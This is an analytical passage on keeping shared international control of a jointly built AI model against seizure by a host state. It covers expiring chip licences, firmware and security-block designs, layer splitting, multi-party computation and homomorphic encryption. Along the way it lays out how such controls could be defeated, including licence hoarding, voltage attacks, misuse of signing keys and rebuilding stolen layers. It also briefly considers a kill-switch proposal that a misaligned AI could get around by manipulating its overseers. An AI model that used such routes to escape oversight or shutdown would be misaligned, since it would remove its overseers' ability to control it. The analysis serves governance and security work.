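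Only one of the 24 crew members had ever done an in-flight destruction drill. The aircraft carried no shredder, and its only suitable tool was a blunt fire axe about 16 inches long. The crew mostly attacked screens and controls, which were within reach and broke easily, while the more important tuners and signal processors survived. One team packed its secret papers into a cabinet and stowed an undamaged laptop in the galley because it believed the aircraft would come down in the sea. Nobody had told its supervisor that the pilot had decided to land. When the Americans got the laptop back, its hard drives were in pieces, and the reviewers believed China had copied them before breaking them.

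A separate Navy report, which CBS News covered when a censored copy came out, found no fault with the crew. The secret review was more critical of how they had protected classified material, but it put most of the blame on the organisations that had failed to train and equip them. Better preparation would surely have helped. Officers in A's data centre would not be working in a falling aircraft, and they could have drills, proper tools and a single switch.

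However, A's guards would already be in the building with the officers, whereas the EP-3 crew were alone until they landed. The officers might also hesitate, since a mistake would destroy a system that three countries had paid for, and they might want to call their capitals first. People tend to put off destroying something they still need, as the EP-3 crew did on a small scale with their secure radio. They destroyed its keys and frequency list in the air but had not yet erased its encryption device when they landed, so they could still use it to report that they were safe.

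China's capture of the cryptographic equipment on the aircraft did far less damage. The designers had expected it to be lost one day. The secrecy of American messages depended on keys that normally changed every day, and a captured device was of little use without the current key. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced all the keys on board except a worldwide key for the Global Positioning System. According to The Intercept, that key had 250,000 users and took nearly two weeks to replace. The reviewers rated the damage from the lost cryptographic material as low, and recommended protecting the information on the computers in the same way, so that losing the equipment would matter less.

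B and C cannot replace the weights in this way, because a stolen model keeps working whatever they do to their keys. But they could make the accelerators depend on something that has to be renewed from outside A, as the Americans did with their code machines.

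## Licences that expire when a holder goes offline

B and C can make the accelerators depend on them by having each accelerator stop unless it regularly receives a new signed permission, an expiring licence. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the train handle that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

A could block a shutdown command by unplugging its cables. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds that no signal will reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. If the accelerators need licences that expire, unplugging the cables also blocks the renewals, so B and C can shut the machines down just by no longer signing renewals.

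### One cycle of a licence

In the design that James Petrie published in *Embedded Off-Switches* in September 2025, a licence goes through four steps:

1. The chip generates a random number, and A's staff or software passes it to the other parties.
2. If a quorum approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into its circuits, and checks that the licence matches the number it issued.
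4. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the chip stops until the next licence arrives.

The random number, which stops A from reusing an old licence, is 128 bits long, so repeats are extremely unlikely. Suppose a million chips each had 10,000 separate licence checks, and each check used two licences a day for five years. They would use about 36 trillion licences in total, and the chance that a new number matched an earlier one would still be about 1 in 10^25.

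The chip only checks signatures, so it doesn't need to contain a secret. This is an advantage over remote attestation, where a thief who extracts the chip's signing key can forge its reports. A has no such key to extract here and must either alter the circuits or obtain signatures from a quorum.

This kind of licence controls the accelerator, not the model it runs. While the licence lasts, A can run the joint model, a downloaded model or an unapproved training program. *Embedded Off-Switches* mentions licences for particular weights or tasks only as future work.

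### Counting work or counting days

This way of licensing AI chips comes largely from a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They called it offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without a connection. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the scheme needs a licence, a usage meter, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy or elapsed time.

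In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) measures a licence's length in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under six days at two billion cycles a second.

An allowance that counts work does not run out while the chip is idle. Suppose that each of A's 40,000 accelerators has enough allowance for 30 days at full speed when A seizes them. If A runs them all, they stop after 30 days. If A runs 4,000 at a time and keeps the others switched on but idle, it can continue for 300 days. (It has to keep them switched on because the allowance in Petrie's later design returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.)

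A licence with an expiry date avoids this problem, since every accelerator stops on the same day whether A has used it or not. But the chip needs a trustworthy clock that keeps running when the main power is off. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker might try to slow the clock by changing its surroundings or interfering with its power supply. B and C would do best to require both a date and an allowance, so that the chip stops at whichever limit comes first.

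A could also save up licences. In the 2024 design, each licence has a serial number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than the last one it used. This prevents A from using a licence twice, but A could still apply for a year's worth of monthly licences in advance. Petrie suggests that the signatories issue a new licence only after the chip sends a signed report showing that it has used the previous one. The random numbers in the later design make saving up licences harder, because nobody can sign a licence for a number that the chip hasn't yet issued. A could still build up a large allowance by renewing early and leaving the chips idle, so B and C should also insist on a maximum allowance.

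### One per cent of a large data centre

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an accelerator under RAND's scheme falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. The paper compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product through which customers buy licences to unlock some of a processor's functions. The remaining performance presumably lets an honest owner keep the machine running while waiting for a renewal.

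Slowing chips to 1 per cent of full speed would leave a smuggler with a few hundred of them almost no computing power, but A's 40,000 accelerators could still do the work of 400 at full speed. If every part of the chip slowed equally, A could get as much work from the joint model as from 100 copies running normally. It could also train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 24 days. To maintain shared control, B and C would want the accelerators to stop completely.

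### A version for existing chips

Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. A manufacturer could send this firmware to chips it has already sold. Petrie roughly estimated that a demonstration would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months, and thought that existing chips might support licensing within a year. The chips would need to reject unsigned firmware, prevent a return to older versions, and have some memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 has all three features.

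In 2021, Nvidia restricted some of its products to discourage cryptocurrency mining. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler, because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

Limited memory on the chip might force B and C to accept long licences. Petrie guesses that an existing chip has tens or hundreds of unused fuses that could permanently record the licences it has used. If a chip had 60 and burned one for each licence, it could use monthly licences for five years. Daily licences would need more than 1,800 fuses over the same period. The chip could instead request a fresh signature each time it starts, as in the later design, but this makes the system more complex.

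Physical attacks are a bigger weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that voltage disturbances, which defeated the Xbox One, can also make some devices accept unauthorised firmware. Petrie expected such attacks to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which offers some protection against smugglers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes periodic authorisation for AI chips. It aims to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, without expecting firmware controls to be perfectly secure.

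A firmware check also depends on the manufacturer's signing key. B and C may hold two of the three keys that sign licences, but the manufacturer alone signs the program that checks those licences. Anyone with the manufacturer's key could produce a version without the check, and every chip would accept it. Petrie considers theft of the key and a disloyal employee. If the manufacturer is based in A, A's government might also order it to sign such a version.

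### Thousands of checks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches* proposes a design intended to remove such single points of failure by using thousands of security blocks, each with its own random number generator, signature check and allowance. Each block also does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops doing it when its allowance runs out.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need up to 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker who disabled one check would gain almost nothing, because faults elsewhere would still ruin the computation. *Embedded Off-Switches* concludes that the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits beside them.

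Suppose A's engineers can disable a block without damage 999 times out of 1,000. Their chance of disabling 5,000 blocks on one chip without damage is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 per cent. They would ruin about 150 accelerators for each one they freed.

This calculation assumes that A attacks the blocks one by one. If the blocks all shared a design error, A might open them all at once. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several types of block, including some that need no random numbers and some that use no cryptography. The last type compares parts of a long secret that the signatories also know. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, which gradually reveal the secret, an attacker would still need about a year of guessing to forge a licence for such a block.

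The paper says much less about how long the whole chip would resist a government. The main threat it considers is a secret project outside government, with perhaps $1 billion, that wants to unlock chips on a large scale. It calls an open attack by a state on chips in its possession the "ambitious" case. It lists defences, such as circuits too small for the most common editing tools, but doesn't estimate the time or money a state would need.

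The design's main security goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. It could meet this goal and still let A free 400 accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance* adds that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them. B and C would probably also want the whole chip inside a tamper-responding enclosure.

### How long a licence should last

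Even if nobody can defeat the blocks, A keeps whatever time remains on the current licence. If A seizes the data centre just after a 30-day renewal, every accelerator works normally for 30 days. A seizure on a random date would leave A with 15 days on average, but A chooses the date and will presumably wait for a renewal. A can also spend the 30 days attacking the chips, and if it succeeds before the licence expires, it can keep using the accelerators without interruption.

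B and C can shorten this period by issuing shorter licences. But a chip cannot distinguish a seizure from a network failure. Licences that let an honest A keep working through a two-week failure also let a dishonest A keep working for at least two weeks after a seizure.

In the table, B and C renew each licence to its full length halfway through its life. The last column uses the earlier assumption that the site trains at 40 per cent of its maximum speed.

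| Length of licence | Outage that an honest A can always survive | Longest use after a seizure | Training operations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 7 × 10^26 |
| 7 days | 3½ days | 7 days | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 10^24 |

Even a seven-day licence would give A enough time to train a model comparable to most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A one-day licence would give it enough time to train about four models like Kimi K2.5. Only a licence of a few hours would prevent A from completing a useful training run, and A might not need to train a model if it could already use the joint one.

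With licences that short, ordinary failures become dangerous. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licences that last for days, so that the parties have time to restore communication by satellite or send the licences on a storage device. B's and C's officials could not personally approve hourly renewals for 40,000 accelerators, so their computers would have to sign automatically and would become attractive targets. An attacker who destroyed enough of the signing keys could stop the machines permanently, so the parties would need several protected backups.

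Frequent renewals also require more data to leave the building. *Embedded Off-Switches* puts the random numbers sent for each renewal at about 10 kilobytes, presumably per accelerator, which comes to 400 megabytes for the whole site. Since encrypted weights look much like random numbers, a spy could try to hide stolen weights among them. Moving a one-terabyte model out this way would take 2,500 renewals, which is nearly seven years if renewals are daily and about 15 weeks if they are hourly.

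Short licences also make political pressure more effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a pause button for AI, with renewal automatic in normal times and refused by the authorities in an emergency. But B and C could also refuse renewal in an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing rights. A would have a few weeks to negotiate under a 30-day licence, but under a one-day licence it would have to give way or lose the system by the next morning. The threat would be stronger if A's hospitals and power stations relied on the system, though B and C might then be less willing to carry it out.

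*Hardware-Level Governance* calls this the main objection to switching off chips remotely, because many states would not accept a foreign power having such leverage over them. A two-of-three quorum only partly answers the objection. B and C can still act together, so A might insist on long licences before agreeing to build the data centre.

The parties could agree on monthly licences in quiet times and daily ones in a crisis, which is probably better than a fixed length. But A would see any change to daily licences as a sign that B and C expected a seizure, or were planning to switch the system off. A might then act while it still had most of a month left on its current licence.

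### When the reports stop

Suppose B and C normally receive an hourly attestation report from every accelerator, and one morning the reports stop. A may have seized the data centre, or a digger may have cut a cable.

The length of the silence helps B and C tell these explanations apart. Suppose network faults silence the site for at least a day twice a year, and for at least a week once in 20 years. Suppose also that B and C put the chance of a seizure in any year at 1 in 100, and that a seizure would always lead to a silence of at least a week. After one silent day, the chance that A has seized the system is about 0.5 per cent. After a silent week it is about 17 per cent, which is enough to justify preparing a response but hardly enough to justify bombing a data centre.

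B and C can learn more by asking A. If the fault is real, A can let their inspectors into the building, connect them by telephone and show them the broken equipment. If A refuses all of this, its refusal is much stronger evidence than the silence that it went offline deliberately. A could stage a fault to gain a few days, but it would have to keep the inspectors out of the machine hall.

Expiring licences make the silence less dangerous. If the licences have expiry dates, B and C can tell from when they last signed when the accelerators should stop. They can wait until then and check whether the site has cooled, rather than decide immediately what the silence means. If the licences limit only the amount of computation, B and C know how much A has left but not when A will use it.

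### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that replacing accelerators that lack built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Designers might need one to four years to add the controls to all leading accelerators, and the old generation would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the replacement would be complete between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034.

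Petrie and Aarne caution that the second period would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because new chips would then take longer to outnumber old ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, CNAS adds four years for widespread use to its development estimate, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Adding separate parts to existing accelerators would be faster, but A could remove those parts more easily. Firmware would be the fastest option but the least resistant to physical attack.

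Even after the old accelerators had become too slow for frontier training, A could run stolen weights on any that it had kept.

### The Chip Security Act

In December 2026, the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which deals with a different problem. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes it as one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. The House of Representatives had approved its own version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

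The Act was still not law in early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators were expected to publish the final text that month, so its terms could still change.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of its becoming law. The mechanism would have to help establish whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. Signals that reveal a chip's location would qualify, but so would periodic visits by auditors. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, which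 would give a smuggler time to prepare.

The March text would also require the government to write a rule on reporting when a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. A missing confirmation would therefore be a reason to investigate, which is about as much as B and C could conclude from a day's silence. The government would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so if the law passed in December 2026, they might not be required until December 2030.

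The industry disagrees about whether location tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America says Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this. The company has introduced location checks for some overseas cloud providers.

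Nvidia opposes kill switches and argued in a 2025 blog post that hackers and other hostile actors could exploit an off switch built into a chip. This is a reasonable concern, and O'Gara and colleagues also warn that attackers could misuse enforcement mechanisms to disrupt legitimate work. Requiring a quorum would make it harder for one government to abuse the switch but would not prevent a hacker from exploiting a mistake in the circuits.

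In the usual design for a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. If the reply is late or never comes, the owner may have to answer questions, but the chip continues to work.

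Engineers could make a chip stop whenever it fails to confirm its location, which would be a kind of expiring licence. The March text of the Chip Security Act does not require this, since an auditor's visit can satisfy its requirements. It also covers only chips that leave the United States, so if A were the United States, it would not apply to A's domestic data centres.

Even a perfect location check would not reveal a seizure in the three-country example, because B and C agreed to put the accelerators in A, and they would still be there after the seizure. Location checks would help B and C more only if they kept some of the accelerators outside A.

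## Splitting weights and computing power across countries

B and C could also keep part of the joint model's computation outside A, so that A's machines cannot run the model alone. B and C could then stop the model at any time by switching off their own machines, whereas a signature requirement works only while some device in A enforces it. American planners had a similar aim in 1946, when they proposed spreading atomic plants among several nations.

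Engineers could divide the work in three ways:

- In layer splitting, each country runs some of the model's layers and passes the results to the next country.
- In secure multi-party computation, each country has a share of every weight. The sites compute together, and none of them sees a complete weight.
- In homomorphic encryption, the model runs while encrypted, and the countries share the key that decrypts its answers.

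Layer splitting already works at a usable speed, but A can read its part of the model. The other two methods would leave A with nothing readable, but they run large models thousands of times too slowly. None of the three stops A from using its own accelerators for a different model, but if the states divided the 40,000 Rubins equally, A would have only about 13,300 of them.

### Passing the work from country to country

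A language model is a stack of layers, often 80 or more. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines it with its own weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Suppose country A has the first third of the layers, B the middle third and C the last. A sends its output to B, and B sends its output to C. C then chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one) and sends it to A, which starts on the following token.

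Light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel 8,000 kilometres through glass fibre. If the sites are that far apart, the three hops take 120 milliseconds, so one conversation can produce about eight tokens a second, before allowing for calculation time. This is faster than most people read, but a chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long would take at least 3 hours and 20 minutes. Volunteers have achieved a similar speed. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites six tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights on Petals, a system in which each participant runs a few layers.

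The delay does not limit how many conversations the sites can handle at once, because they can work on other conversations while one is in transit. The traffic between sites is also modest. In the 72-billion-weight model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. Ten thousand simultaneous conversations would send about 11 gigabits a second over each link, well within the capacity of an undersea cable.

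If A seizes its site, B and C can stop answering its requests. They don't have to get a signal into A or wait for a licence to expire, and this works even if A can open its chips. But they do have to notice the seizure, because their machines will process whatever A sends until they disconnect. They also have to guard their own sites, because A can complete the model if its spies copy the missing layers.

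### Rebuilding the missing layers

A could try to train substitutes for the layers it lacks. It would have its own third of the model. It also sees every list that goes to B and every token that comes back from C, so if it had planned ahead, it would have a record of the inputs and outputs of the other two thirds. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) used similar records to make models smaller. The method removes a block of layers and trains a small network to reproduce the block's recorded outputs from its recorded inputs. However, it removes the block that changes its input least, which is presumably the easiest to replace.

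Other experiments suggest that reasoning is hard to restore. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained the rest on the original models' answers. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, a Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 79.3 per cent to 0.9 per cent after the cut and recovered to 51.5 per cent after retraining. A Qwen model fell from 89.4 to 2.1 per cent and recovered to 65.2. A third model, which had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original, scored 23.9 per cent, about half the original's score. Smaller cuts can do damage that simple tests miss. According to *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), a model that had lost two or three layers no longer improved when it reasoned for longer.

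Shrestha and colleagues joined the remaining layers without replacing the missing ones, and did most of their work on a single accelerator. A could insert new layers of the original size and train them on thousands of accelerators. But A would lack two thirds of the model rather than a quarter, and it would no longer have the original to learn from, only the answers it had saved.

The layers that A has would still be somewhat useful. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes attacks that recovered only the first layers of small image-recognition networks. The more layers an attacker had, the less data it needed to retrain the rest.

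Long and colleagues propose a way to make stolen parts harder to combine. Suppose B starts multiplying every number it sends to C by 3, and C adjusts its weights to divide by 3. The model gives the same answers as before, but B's new layers no longer work with C's old ones. The real method uses large random matrices instead of 3 and changes them repeatedly, so a spy who copied B's layers in March and C's in June would have parts that don't match. When the researchers joined mismatched layers from a model with a billion weights, the resulting model performed no better than a random one, and repairing it took about 60 per cent of the computation needed to train it from scratch. Changing the matrices every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the running time and 10 per cent to the memory needed.

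This protection assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small share of the machines, but A has a third. An attacker who sees the same input pass a boundary before and after a change may also be able to calculate the matrix. Long and colleagues consider this impractical in a large public network, but A runs the first layers and could send the same prompt repeatedly while its spies watched the link between B and C.

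Having to repeat 60 per cent of the training is also less of an obstacle to a state than to a group of volunteers. Suppose the joint model took 10^27 operations to train. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, A's 13,300 Rubins would need about 124 days to repeat all the training, or about 74 days to do 60 per cent of it. With all 40,000 Rubins, those times would fall to 41 and 25 days. Dividing the accelerators therefore gives B and C more additional time than the mismatched layers do. A might need to repeat well below 60 per cent of the training, since its own layers still fit together and it has examples of what the others do, but nobody has tested this on a large model.

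The lists of numbers that pass between sites can also reveal what users asked. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) notes recent attacks that reconstructed a user's input from these numbers. B and C might welcome this as a way to check how A uses the model, but A might refuse to use it for anything secret.

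### Where the whole model exists during training

Splitting a model's layers across countries protects little if A already has a complete copy from training. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes two main ways to train a model across several sites. In data-parallel training, every site has the whole model, trains it on different data, and exchanges corrections with the other sites. In pipeline training, each site has only some of the layers.

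The largest models trained over long distances have used data-parallel methods. Sites normally exchange corrections after every step, which is too much traffic for ordinary internet connections. Lidin and colleagues had each participant take 30 steps alone and then send a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. They trained a 72-billion-weight model this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023. Participants could join and leave freely, but each had a full copy of the model.

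Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also gives each site its own copy of the model. A central program merges the sites' changes as soon as a minimum number of sites have reported. The paper calls this minimum a quorum, but it exists to let training continue when a site drops out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and matched the quality of training in one data centre. This resilience weakens shared control. If A left halfway through training, it would keep a full copy of the model and could continue alone. B and C could also continue, so A would not have a monopoly, but none of the three would have a veto.

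Pipeline training avoids complete copies of the weights but has so far produced much smaller models. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a model with 8.6 billion weights that 330 machines, mostly consumer ones, trained over the internet in 40 days. The model was divided into seven stages, and each machine held only one. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as training in a data centre. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, nearly 4,000 times fewer than the 10^26 that recent frontier models needed. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23, some 200 times fewer than those frontier models.

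Three governments with dedicated cables could exchange data much faster than volunteers with home connections. Training on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, with layers that pass on 8,192 numbers per token as in Covenant-72B, would require each link to carry about 150 gigabits a second in each direction, since corrections travel back through the layers. Avraham and colleagues compressed this kind of traffic about 100-fold in a model with 8.6 billion weights, and the same compression would reduce the requirement to about 1.5 gigabits a second. Traffic therefore does not seem to rule out training a frontier model this way, although a result from a model that size is weak evidence about one with a trillion weights.

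Backups could undo the arrangement, because a set of saved layers from every site is a complete model. Engineers save the weights regularly because large training runs often fail. In the Agora run, no participant had all the weights, but services hosted by Pluralis, the company behind the project, saved the run's progress. B and C should therefore insist that each country back up only its own layers, within its own borders, or that the states store backups as secret shares.

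*All is Not Lost* (2025) describes how to continue training without backups when a stage disappears, by replacing it with a weighted average of its neighbours. A could also use this method to replace a missing layer, but it fails when several consecutive stages disappear together. B and C should therefore hold long unbroken blocks of layers rather than, for example, every third layer. Unbroken blocks also require fewer hops.

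### Redundancy or a veto

If each country has a different third of the layers, all three have to take part to run the model. To let any two run it, each country needs two thirds of the layers, arranged so that every pair has them all. The table assumes that each site is out of action 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| | Each country has one third | Each country has two thirds |
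|---|---|---|
| Countries needed to run the model | All three | Any two |
| What A has after a seizure | One third | Two thirds |
| What A and C have if they conspire | Two thirds | The whole model |
| Time the model is unavailable each year | About 11 days | Less than 3 hours |

The second arrangement is much more reliable, but a single betrayal does more harm. With a two-of-three signing key, A and C could approve one run against B's wishes, and C could still refuse to approve the next. If each country instead holds two thirds of the model's layers, A and C could combine their files once, and A would have the whole model permanently. A might not even need the help of C's government, since one disloyal technician in C could copy the missing third.

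If each country holds one third of the model's layers, C can halt the system by switching off its machines. A ship's anchor could also halt it by damaging a cable between sites, though spare cables along different routes would reduce that risk. An attack on any one site would deprive all three countries of the model. They might accept losing it for 11 days if they used it for research, but probably not if they used it for air defence or a hospital system. If A came to depend on the model for such things, it would have a legitimate reason to ask for two thirds of the layers.

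### Computing on secret shares

With secure multi-party computation, country A could not read even one layer of the model. Multiplying a weight that is split into shares by a number everyone knows is easy. Each country multiplies its own share, as in threshold signing, and the results combine into the right answer. If the other number is also secret and split into shares, the answer depends on products such as A's share of one number times B's share of the other. Neither country can compute these products alone, so they have to exchange disguised numbers to work them out. Comparing two secret numbers takes even more exchanges, and a language model does these multiplications and comparisons billions of times.

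Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems that run language models on shared or encrypted data. They found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. The table gives some published results, with their projections for a model the size of the largest Llama 3.

| System | Method | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected time per token, 405 billion weights |
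|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Shares, two parties and a dealer | 23 to 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| PUMA | Shares, three parties | 2.7 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Shares and homomorphic encryption, two parties | 14 minutes | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 questions at once | Homomorphic encryption | 52 seconds | 44 minutes |
| NEXUS, one question | Homomorphic encryption | About 28 minutes | 23 hours |

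An ordinary system running a model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds. SIGMA's time looks best partly because it leaves out the preparation, in which a dealer has to send the parties 255 to 419 gigabytes of random data that they can use only once. For a model with 405 billion weights, Das and colleagues project 4.9 terabytes of this data, and another 188 gigabytes of traffic per token. The three states would also have to agree on a dealer, who could leak B's secrets to A.

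Long distances would make the computation even slower. PUMA's result comes from machines on a fast local network, but *Beyond Latency* (2026) argues that such networks are a poor test because it is hard to guarantee that servers in one building will not collude. Its main tests assume a round trip of 70 milliseconds for a message and its reply. Between sites 8,000 kilometres apart, a round trip would take 80 milliseconds, so every thousand sequential round trips would add 80 seconds.

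Recent progress has been steady but far too slow to close the gap. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran models 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than SIGMA, with keys 20 to 24 per cent smaller. Cutting SIGMA's projected 6.4 minutes to the 120 milliseconds of layer splitting would take about 20 successive speedups of 1.5 times. FuseFSS also treats the weights as public by default, because its purpose is to hide the user's question. Like most of these systems, it assumes that every party follows the rules, even if it tries to learn more than it should. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a government preparing a seizure.

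Training on shares is further from being practical. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) tested prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a small set of extra numbers. Over a link of 100 megabits a second with a delay of 80 milliseconds, the standard method took 7,287 seconds per update, and a new method took 211. Training Covenant-72B took more than 110,000 updates. That many would take 25 years at 7,287 seconds each and about nine months at 211 seconds, even though each prompt-tuning update changes far fewer numbers than a real training step does.

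The states would therefore have to train the model in readable form and divide it into shares afterwards. They could train it by layer splitting, and each country would then turn its own layers into shares and delete the originals. B and C could not be sure that A had deleted its layers, but A would at least not have their layers.

### Running the model encrypted

Homomorphic encryption may be an exception to the argument that weights have to be readable before anyone can use them, because it allows computation on encrypted numbers. In a simple example, B hides the number 5 by adding a secret 9 and sends A the result, 14. A adds 2 and sends back 16. B subtracts the 9 and gets 7, which is 5 + 2, although A never saw the 5 or the 7. Real schemes also allow multiplication, so A could run a whole model this way. But an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before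 a slow operation called bootstrapping has to refresh it.

All the machines could then be in A. The weights, questions and answers would stay encrypted, and each state would hold a share of the key that decrypts the answers. If A seized the machines, it could keep running the model but could not read the output.

The obstacle is that encrypted computation is slow. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (October 2026), Kanpak and Unat generated text with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Each token required 1,072 bootstraps and took 544 seconds on an H100 accelerator, down from 4,715 seconds before their improvements. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they project that the bootstraps alone would take 0.44 hours per token. In *TurboFHE* (November 2026), You, Yang and colleagues processed a 128-token prompt with a model of that size in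 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those times don't include generating a reply.

Shared control would probably be even slower than Kanpak and Unat's system. Their system is designed to hide a customer's question from the company that runs the model, so the machine that does the computation has the weights in readable form. B and C also need to hide the weights from A, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

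One proposal for an AI kill switch would use this encryption from the start of training. Secret custodians would each hold part of the key, and it would take a quorum of them to send the AI a question or read its answer. The proposal would also use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide the workings of the program that uses the key, so nobody would ever see the whole key. If the AI behaved badly, the custodians would destroy enough key parts to leave it unable to understand or affect the world, and any stolen copy of the weights would be useless too.

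Critics replied that people must read the decrypted output to judge whether the AI is misbehaving, so a clever AI could manipulate them instead of breaking the encryption. They also argued that a shutdown switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would work nearly as well. The first objection is strong if the threat is a runaway AI. The second fails if the threat is a seizure, because A's guards control the server room and could remove the switch, while the encryption would still work. The scheme is therefore better suited to restraining A than to restraining the AI. However, its supporters concede that it would need a lot of computing power, and on current figures it is impractical for any model worth seizing.

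### Protecting only the most valuable part

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel suggests avoiding most of this slowdown by protecting only a small part of the system. Goertzel's organisation, SingularityNET, is building an AI network that runs on many people's computers, so somebody could copy part of it and give the copy harmful goals. The network reasons partly by explicit logic, and Goertzel thinks its most valuable skill is choosing which step of reasoning to take next. The computers would hold this skill only as secret shares and would use multi-party computation to reveal one step at a time. Everything else would run at normal speed. A thief who copied any one machine would still lack the skill that makes the whole network capable.

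This depends on a small part of the system being both essential and hard to replace. An ordinary language model may have no such part. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing a single layer can ruin a model's arithmetic, so a small part can be essential. But if A had all the other layers and a record of what the missing one did, it would have much less to rebuild than if it lacked two thirds of the model. Goertzel's design may do better because its protected part keeps changing, but the network would be easy to copy early on, before that part had learned much.

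Goertzel also accepts that a corrupt group of participants could misuse the system, and that an attacker could collect enough of its answers to train an imitation. A could train an imitation under any of these designs, since it would receive answers legitimately until the seizure. If the joint model handled 10,000 conversations at once, each at eight tokens a second, and a third of them were A's, A could save 94 billion tokens in about 40 days. The model that lost half its layers was trained on the same amount of text and recovered only about half its maths score. But A might have years to collect answers, and B and C could slow it down only by limiting its use of a system it had helped to pay for.

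## Training the model to refuse without a quorum

Encryption, licences and splitting control things around the model, such as its file or the chips it runs on. B and C could also try to train the model itself to work only for a quorum. Before a sensitive task, it would check for valid approval from two states, and it would decline if A had asked alone.

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. To make refusal depend on a quorum's approval, they would give the model many examples of the same task with and without that approval, and reward it for doing the task only when the quorum had approved it.

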